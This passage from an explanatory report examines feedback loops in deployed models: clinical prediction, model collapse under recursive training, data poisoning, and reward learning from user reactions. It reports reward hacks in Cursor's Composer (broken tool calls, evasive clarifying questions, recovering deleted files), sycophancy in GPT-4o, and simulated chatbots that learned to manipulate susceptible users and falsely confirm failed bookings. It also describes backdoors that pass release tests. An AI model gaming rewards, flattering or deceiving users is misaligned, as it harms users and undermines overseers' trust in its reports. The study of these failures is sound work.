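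As in the policing example, discarding older data made things worse. Retraining on only the past year's records was among the worst options, while keeping all the data, including the original training set, slowed the rise in false alarms. A model trained on the earliest records and never updated did much worse than one updated on clean data, but better than one updated on records its own predictions had influenced. False alarms also grew more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only part of the time.

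Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis because every false alarm that a doctor trusts in the simulation ends in death. Vaid and colleagues criticize earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme example. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. For a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, the model predicts 9%. The hospital withholds ECMO from such patients, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the model cannot learn that these patients would now benefit. Unlike the bank, the hospital has accurate records of what happened to the patients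 it refused, but those records only show outcomes without ECMO.

### Why good accuracy can accompany harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a harmful model can look better after launch than before. In their example, a cancer center wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation.

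In a hypothetical example, 500 patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 500 have fast-growing tumors, and radiotherapy raises their six-month survival from 25% to 40%. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. Once the center reserves radiotherapy for the slow-growing group, 75 more patients die within six months. The AUC rises to 0.68 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

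A model can also help patients while losing accuracy, as version 1 did in the first example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to interpret a change in AUC in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
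| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one treated | harm | benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone treated | benefit | harm |
| Patients with a good expected outcome | No one treated | benefit | harm |
| Patients with a good expected outcome | Everyone treated | harm | benefit |

Real hospitals rarely fit these assumptions, because they usually treat some patients and not others, and their mix of patients changes. The table is still a good argument against any rule for retraining or withdrawing a model because its AUC is falling.

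Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is no more reliable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after launch has changed no outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. In the first example, the recorded rate was 20% instead of the predicted 40% because treatment spared 40 patients. A release gate that compares predictions with the latest outcomes would fail version 1, which helped patients, and pass version 2, which would harm them. Testing against a frozen reference set from before launch would catch version 2's mistake, as long as the group's untreated risk has not changed since.

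### What the remedies assume

One remedy is to record who received treatment because of a prediction and give the next version that information as an input. The model could then learn that the group's risk is 20% with treatment and 40% without. This works only if the data include similar untreated patients, and the first example has none after launch. It also requires software that logs whether staff acted on each prediction. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, models tended to rely too heavily on the extra input, and retrained versions did worse on later patients.

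Another remedy is to leave treated patients out of training. Adam and colleagues found that dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. However, dropping these patients raised the AUC even without a feedback loop, so the result may not carry over to other data. Vaid and colleagues found that neither this method nor the extra input fully restored specificity after retraining. Dropping flagged patients removes many of the patients who die, and deaths are already rare in the data. It also brings back selective labels, because the new records contain nobody from the high-risk group. The model must then rely on old records for that group, which assumes that its untreated risk has stayed the same.

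A third approach, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention, estimates what would happen to a patient under a given treatment or with no treatment. This assumes that ordinary hospital records contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A doctor's unrecorded impression can bias the estimate, as the loan officers' interviews did.

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that reweighting, which corrected the patrol records, cannot work when a fixed threshold determines who gets treated. They used a trial at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, that randomly assigned some of 1,518 discharged patients to get a follow-up phone call. The patients who were not assigned a call serve as a random holdout for comparing two scores that predict readmission.

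An analysis of only those patients needed a trial of more than 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting that the newer score was better. The researchers' method needed a trial of about 200, because it also uses the patients who got a call, reweighting them to resemble patients without one. It depends on good estimates of each patient's risk without a call and of the call's effect.

Where randomization is impossible, analysts can compare patients just above the treatment threshold with those just below it. Retraining complicates this because the same patient might be above the threshold under one version of the model and below it under another. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) handles this by calculating the score each patient would have received under other versions and thresholds.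 In one simulation, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance at preventive care by 24.0 percentage points, when the true figure was 24.7. The method works only if the hospital can reconstruct old versions and thresholds, and it measures the benefit only for patients near the threshold.

### Evidence from working hospitals

The measured losses above come from simulations, and direct evidence of a hospital's model going through this cycle is hard to find. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, suggests that many models in clinical use have no strategy for updating.

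Scotland's national health service has largely avoided the problem by not retraining. Its SPARRA score estimates the risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months for almost the whole population, and family doctors can see it. The service recalculates the scores every month, but version 3 of the model ran unchanged from 2013 to 2023. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018. Doctors were already using version 3 then, so any admissions it helped prevent are missing from those records. The team also trained a model once, as of May 2014, and found that its accuracy did not drop significantly up to 2017. Version 4 will also run without repeated retraining.

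A fixed model can also predict less accurately than a retrained one. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a 2026 study, compared retraining schedules on past records that included major disruptions. Weekly retraining gave an average squared error of 0.113, against 0.123 for a model that never changed. But the study only simulated predictions, and the model had no influence on care, so the result shows the benefit of retraining without the feedback loop.

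The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, shows how hard it is to interpret accuracy after launch. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 article for clinicians, reports that in a test at one large academic center, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful prevention could partly explain a low AUC like this. That is possible, but the effect would have to be large. If the model would otherwise have caught 60% of cases, treatment would have had to prevent two-thirds of those for the model's measured sensitivity to fall to one-third.

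Accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend cluster-randomized trials, in which only some care teams or hospitals get the model and researchers compare patient outcomes between the groups. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, and by then the model may need retraining and another trial.

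## What happens when a model trains on its own output?

The hospital models in the last section learned from outcomes that their predictions had changed. A generative model can affect its training data more directly, by writing it. A company might retrain a chatbot on its logged answers, or on web pages that an earlier version helped to write. Repeating this can lead to model collapse, which begins with the loss of rare cases.

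### How rare cases disappear

Any finite sample misses some rare items. For example, a large body of text might contain 100 unusual words that each occur once. If a model that has learned the word frequencies perfectly generates a new text of the same length, on average 37 of those words are missing, another 37 appear once, and 26 appear at least twice. The next model is trained only on the new text, so it gives the 37 missing words a probability of zero, and they never reappear. It gives words that appeared twice double their original probability. As a group, the rare words keep their share of the text on average, but fewer of them are left after each round.

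Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast this happens when each model trains only on the previous one's text. Their formula gives these chances of survival for rare words.

| Times the word occurs in the original text | Still there after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 82% | 18% |
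| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 86% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as many generations.

### A bell curve that narrows

The same loss occurs with numbers. Suppose a model of people's heights is a bell curve (a Gaussian). Each generation draws 100 heights from the previous curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the heights from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the previous curve's mean does, so the fitted variance is slightly too low, averaging (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 of the previous variance.

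After t generations, the expected variance is therefore 0.99ᵗ of the original. That is 37% after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Most runs fall below this average, because a few with unusually wide curves pull it up. After 100 generations, half of all runs have less than about 13% of the original variance.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at its original value. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero. This happens because random rises and falls do not cancel when they multiply. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) proposes a way to remove this kind of bias from larger generative models,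 but that method also only slows the collapse.

Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million samples per generation, sampling error alone would take about a million generations to cause collapse. Experiments with real models show a decline within a few generations, so other errors must matter more. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the model may be too simple for the data, as when it fits one bell curve to data with two peaks, and that the training procedure may introduce errors of its own.

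### The first demonstrations

Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on Wikipedia text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the training set, and the researchers trained the next generation on these continuations.

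When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points. When they included a random 10% of it in every generation, perplexity got only slightly worse, although those models also trained for twice as long. Even the worst perplexity was better than the 115 measured before any training on Wikipedia, so the models had kept part of what they learned. The output narrowed over the generations, with more text that the first model would have given a high probability. Later generations also made new errors, producing some text that the first model would never have written.

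In *Self-Consuming Generative Models go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared image generators trained on generated images alone, on generated images plus a fixed set of real ones, and on generated images plus new real ones each time (described in Rice University's *Breaking MAD*). They concluded that without enough fresh real data in every generation of the model, either the quality or the variety of the images keeps falling.

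### Adding generated data instead of replacing real data

Most of these experiments replaced the old data in each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that in practice data accumulate, since old web pages remain when new ones appear. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. They had each generation write as many stories as the original set contained, then trained a new model from scratch.

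When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose with each generation, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. Having more data does not explain this, because models still got worse, though more slowly, in a control experiment where the training set grew just as fast but contained only generated stories. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), many studies have found that keeping the original data limits the error.

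Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. The "real" stories in the main experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment did not test whether a model can keep the full variety of human writing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the benefit with linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. The first model learns from T real examples with d inputs each. In every later generation, the latest model supplies new outputs for the same inputs, with random noise of variance σ². The first model's expected error is c = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

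| Data for each new model | Expected error after n generations | n = 10 | n = 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated data only | c × n | 10c | 100c | no limit |
| Latest generated data only, in growing amounts | about c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | 2.9c | 5.2c | no limit |
| Real data and all generated data so far | c × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | 1.55c | 1.63c | 1.64c |

When each model's output replaces the previous training data, the next model inherits all of its predecessor's error and adds its own, so the loop gain is one. When the output is added to the existing data instead, the noise from generation i affects only 1/i of the training set. It therefore contributes c/i² to the squared error, and these contributions add up to a finite total, c × π²/6.

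The error can still be large even though it is bounded. Its limit is 64% above its starting value, c, so a poor first model leads to poor successors. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, find the same 64% increase in the simpler task of estimating an average. They point out that a learner that ignored all the generated data would do better, because its error would stay at c. Accumulating data therefore reduces the harm from self-training in this setting without making self-training useful.

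Amin and colleagues also consider a system that receives some real data in every round but cannot tell it from generated data. If at most half of the new data is generated, the squared error of the estimated average falls roughly in proportion to 1/t over t rounds, as it would with clean data. If three quarters is generated, the error falls only as 1/√t, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds rather than 10 times as many.

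The standard way to train a classifier is to choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Once more than half of the new labels come from earlier models, this approach can stop improving, even when the rule is as simple as a single cut-off on a line. Amin and colleagues construct methods that keep improving whatever share of the labels comes from earlier models, but they do not address how much computation these methods need.

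### When generated labels amplify a bias

A classifier's own labels can also end up in its training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a photo-tagging service where some users write their own tags and others accept automatic ones. The developer later collects all the tagged photos and retrains the classifier on them.

Suppose some photos of women in hospitals contain no clue whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse, and humans tag two-thirds of them "nurse". A classifier that always picks the most likely tag will tag them all "nurse". If it tags half of the new photos and humans tag the rest, the share tagged "nurse" rises to 83%. A classifier that instead picked "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would keep the share at 67%, but it would be right about only 56% of the women, compared with 67% for always picking "nurse".

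Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the model's labels stays close to the bias in its training data. Let δ be the largest possible gap between the two. If each round adds m examples with human labels and g with the model's labels, the total amplification never exceeds

δ × (m + g)/m.

With a gap of 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points if people label half of the new examples, and 20 points if they label a tenth. The limit is d/(1 − k), the formula for a repeated error, where d is the gap and the loop gain k is the model's share of the new labels. It assumes that the model does not affect which photos people take. It also assumes that people keep labeling new examples, because without human labels the formula gives no limit.

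Random sampling keeps δ small because it reproduces the proportions in the data. Taori and Hashimoto found that feedback made generated text more toxic and repetitive. They also found that random sampling was much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which may explain part of the decline they saw. In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, making the output less random also sped up the decline when generated stories replaced the old ones.

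### Code models that review their own work

If a model's output contains errors, one remedy is to check it before training on it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested this with four code-writing models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs, a review step selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those.

One group of models trained on their own programs without any review. A second group trained only on programs that passed fixed external rules, which required them either to compile or to be long enough and not too repetitive. In a third group, each model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the top-scoring quarter. The table shows the share of problems solved at the first attempt on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks. For each kind of review, it includes only the best-scoring version.

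| Model | Before | No review | External rules | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting score. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but their results only partly support this. On this test, three of the four models did best with self-review. On another set of tasks (MBPP+), StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better without any review than with either kind shown here.

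Their stronger evidence against self-review is the quality of the programs it accepted. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 33.4% of the unreviewed programs passed an execution check, compared with 32.0% of those accepted by self-review and 89.8% of those accepted by the compile check. In the clearest case of failure, a model gave its own programs higher and higher scores while its test results fell. Song and colleagues prove that if a model gives the same high rating to everything it is likely to write, selecting by those ratings has the same effect as no selection.

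The compile check still failed to prevent the decline, probably because it tests so little. For example, a program that sorts a list in the wrong order can compile. Comparing each program's output with known correct answers would be a stronger check, but none of the main review rules did this.

Other research also suggests that outside information helps. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that earlier studies had prevented decline with a verifier, external guidance during generation or fresh real data, while methods that used only the original data and the model's own output had only limited it. The document-sorting pipeline described earlier also used outside information, since its small model learned from a larger model's labels. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) says that theoretical guarantees for iterative training assume an accurate first model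 and a high share of clean data in every round.

Studies also differ in what a new version inherits. In the code experiment, each round continued training the previous round's model, so errors could pass through its parameters as well as the data. Shumailov and colleagues started every generation from the same base model, so errors could pass only through the data. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not show how much inherited parameters add to the decline. A fixed base makes repair simpler, because an operator can undo the effects of generated data by removing it and retraining from that base. A model that inherited its parameters may keep those effects after the data is removed.

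### Models that train on one another

Developers often deliberately train one model on another's output. Microsoft's Phi-3, for example, relies heavily on text from larger models and performs well for its size. But when developers repeatedly train models on each other's output, they can create feedback loops that no single company sees, like those between shopping or trading systems.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats models that train on each other's output as a network. It defines an amplification factor for each model, which measures how strongly an error in the generated data it receives carries over into its next version. The factor depends partly on how much generated data the model uses. When models feed each other in a circle, the geometric mean of their factors is the average amount by which an error is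 multiplied each round.

Suppose models A and B train on each other's output but not their own. If A multiplies errors by 1.5 and B by 0.5, the gain is √(1.5 × 0.5) = 0.87, so small errors fade even though A makes them larger. If B's factor is 0.8 instead, the gain is 1.10 and stability is no longer guaranteed. A company that tested only B would see a factor below one in both cases.

Stability can also reduce variety across the network. Wei and colleagues show that exchanging generated data makes the models more alike, even if each has its own source of real data. They checked the theory on simple artificial data and small images. The theory assumes a balance point exists and describes only behavior near it, so it does not predict what will happen across the web as a whole.

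### Looking for generated text

If operators could recognize generated text, they could limit its share of the training data. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) measures three properties of a whole collection of text: its range of vocabulary, how quickly its rarer word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable it is. The collection's score is the distance between these measurements and those of text written before generative AI was common.

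The score separated human from generated documents with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on which model generated the text. The generators were small, and each test used only 12 documents of each kind. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean collections initially flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic ones. Setting the threshold with a separate clean sample brought the false alarm rate to between 4% and 7% in every field. But most of these texts came from templates, and real contracts or medical notes may be harder to classify.

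Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious text improves a model. They mixed eight invented facts into a collection of text that was 70% contaminated and trained a small model on it. The model learned nearly all the facts without any filtering, so there was no damage to repair. Removing the most suspicious 75% of the text also lost two or three of the facts. Aggressive filtering may therefore remove the material that makes real data valuable.

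An operator can avoid this guesswork for its own system's output by labeling the output as the system produces it. Taori and Hashimoto mention that researchers at Google began watermarking the company's machine translations because they worried about training on them. Labeling does not help an operator with output from other companies' models.

Operators can also look for signs of collapse in the model's output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists falling variety in word sequences and an early drop in performance on rare names and cases. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) converts a sample of output sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) and estimates the volume they span, which shrinks toward zero as the sentences become more alike. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, but it does not identify the cause of the loss of variety.

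### Planted examples and contaminated tests

Users can also contaminate training data on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples that make a model worse in general or control how it responds to certain inputs. Xie and Hu describe backdoors, which let a model behave normally until an input contains a particular trigger. In one attack, a backdoor made an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

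A system that retrains on what users send is especially vulnerable to poisoning, because an attacker needs only an ordinary account. A poisoned version may also pass a release gate with normal scores, since ordinary test sets do not contain the trigger. Tests for generated text are not designed to detect poisoning. SynthSentry does not account for deliberate deception, and an attacker can write the planted examples by hand. Users can also influence training through ratings and other reactions, which the next section covers.

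The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these messages only repeated what users had told it to say, so Tay is better evidence of the danger of unfiltered input than of the effects of repeated retraining.

Test questions can enter the training set, which lets a model score well from memory. Song and colleagues therefore also used LiveCodeBench, a coding test designed to avoid this. Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 23.8% to 0.3% after five rounds with the compile check, and to zero with self-review.

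When the system itself supplies test labels, the test can also fail to distinguish an improved version from an unchanged one. Suppose the current version is right 90% of the time, and half of the test set has correct human labels while the other half has labels from the current version. A new version that makes exactly the same predictions scores 90% on the human-labeled half and 100% on the model-labeled half, or 95% overall. A perfect new version scores 100% on the human-labeled half and 90% on the model-labeled half, which is also 95% overall. A frozen reference set with only human labels would show the difference.

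## What does a system learn when users' reactions are its reward?

Users can influence a model without writing any of its training text. When someone accepts a suggestion, clicks a heart or sends an annoyed reply, a company can turn that reaction into a number, called a reward, and use reinforcement learning to train the next version to score higher. This works well as long as the reaction reflects whether the model helped the user. When it doesn't, training still favors whatever gets the better reaction, which can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

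### From a keypress to a number

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

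0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore earns more reward on average by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training on the full version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the increase in the acceptance rate seems to come from dropping suggestions that users would not have accepted.

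Acceptance shows that a programmer wanted the code at that moment, but not that the code works. Recording acceptance also involves guesswork. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the Tab loop in which the software reports a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who reads the code carefully and accepts it after 12 seconds has already been recorded as rejecting it.

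Other reactions also mislead. People click on a headline before reading the article. Few users leave ratings, and those who do may differ from the rest. Code that stays in a project is better evidence, but a programmer may have kept it without checking it. An annoyed follow-up message points to a real problem, but silence can mean that the user was satisfied or gave up. A user may come back every day because a chatbot is useful, or because they have become dependent on it.

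### A new version every five hours

Cursor uses a similar loop for Composer, a larger model that edits code on request and can read files and run commands. Jackson and colleagues described the retraining cycle in 2026:

1. The current version serves users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the reward.
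4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting data from it.

The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the training method learns from the model's own attempts, and an older version's attempts are a poor guide to what the current one would do. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

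Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Federico Cassano of Cursor also cautions in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake.

The company ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The share of edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to the reactions that supply the reward, so they are better evidence that the training worked as intended than that the code improved.

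### Two ways to avoid a bad grade

Cursor reports two reward hacks. In the first, Composer learned to produce broken tool calls, which are invalid requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor was discarding every example that contained one, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward.

Suppose success on some task earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds 20% of the time. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average. Training therefore makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely and everything else more likely, including broken calls, which are not penalized. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but this process requires no intent. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, but do not explain how they discovered it.

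In the second hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from its edits, and the reward function did not penalize it for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, though it has not published the new formula.

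In both cases, the model affected which of its attempts received a grade, much as the bank's refusals determine which loans get a repayment record. Tab's reward deliberately makes silence a safe choice, but a similar safe choice in Composer became a loophole.

The second hack could improve the A/B figures. Suppose Composer receives 60 easy requests, where users keep 90% of its edits, and 40 risky ones, where they keep 50%. If it edits every time, users keep 74 edits out of 100. If it asks a question on 20 of the risky requests instead, they keep 64 out of 80. The persistence rate rises from 74% to 80%, although users get 10 fewer useful edits. There is no evidence that this explains Cursor's 2.28%, but a persistence rate is hard to interpret without the number of edits.

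### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

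That condition is the weak point. A user has to notice a fault soon enough, and the reward has to record it. Users could probably see that tool calls were failing, but Cursor had discarded those examples. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, so a security hole that somebody finds three months later will already have counted as a success.

Even a user who notices a problem may not know the cause. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a post on Cursor's forum, a user complains that the model's quality varies from day to day and suspects that the five-hour releases are the cause, but has no way to check.

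Cursor's later work also shows that cheating in simulations can be caught. In one type of exercise, the company deletes a feature from a program and asks the model to rebuild it. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model sometimes recovered the deleted information from leftover files, and that monitoring tools detected this. Monitoring also caught the clarifying questions in live use. This suggests that checks outside the reward matter more than whether the users are real.

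The best evidence on what users notice comes from chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's model Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. In those where users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average. In those where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it, ratings were well below average. Low ratings therefore identified only the harms that users recognized. The study cannot show that the harmful content itself caused the high ratings, because people choose whether to leave a rating and the researchers could not see how the same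 users would have rated a better answer.

An experiment on sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, gives stronger evidence of cause. In one part of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, so training on those ratings would reward flattery.

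### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Staff chose the changes and approved the release, so the retraining was not autonomous.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

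The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could miss the same problems as the new reward. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that this version stood out partly because users were more likely to return every day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the A/B users liked it.

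The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and users began complaining immediately. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in math, science and coding.

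Users exposed this fault quickly, which supports part of Cursor's argument. But they exposed it through public complaints, while the ratings had favored the faulty version.

OpenAI said it would now block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

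### How much user feedback is too much?

Meta tested versions of its chatbot trained with different amounts of user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies did. The researchers combined this prediction with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

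| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The models trained on hearts therefore tended to end conversations. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply.

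The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely like being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. They suggest developers could also use the heart predictor in a release gate, alongside other checks. Across ten earlier models, its scores correlated with the actual rate of hearts at 0.95. But none of those models had trained directly on hearts, so the correlation may be weaker for models that have learned to raise the predictor's score.

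### When only a few users are susceptible

A model can look good on average while treating a small group of users badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

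When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the systems began giving them within a few rounds of training. A therapy chatbot encouraged drug use if the user wanted to hear that. A booking assistant whose tool always failed learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, using background text that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users and behaved properly with the rest. If a release gate tested 1,000 typical conversations, about 20 would involve susceptible users. Even if the model harmed all 20, its average safety score would fall only from 100% to 98%. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained model looked no different from the original.

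The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved scores on standard safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the therapy and politics models still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that got through. The booking assistant stopped lying about its failed bookings but began discouraging users from booking, which is harder to detect.

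No real person took part, and the researchers designed the users to be exploitable. The background text also made susceptible users easy to recognize, although the effect remained when the researchers left out the statement that these users were gullible. The study shows that ratings can teach a model to target a minority, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Changing what users want

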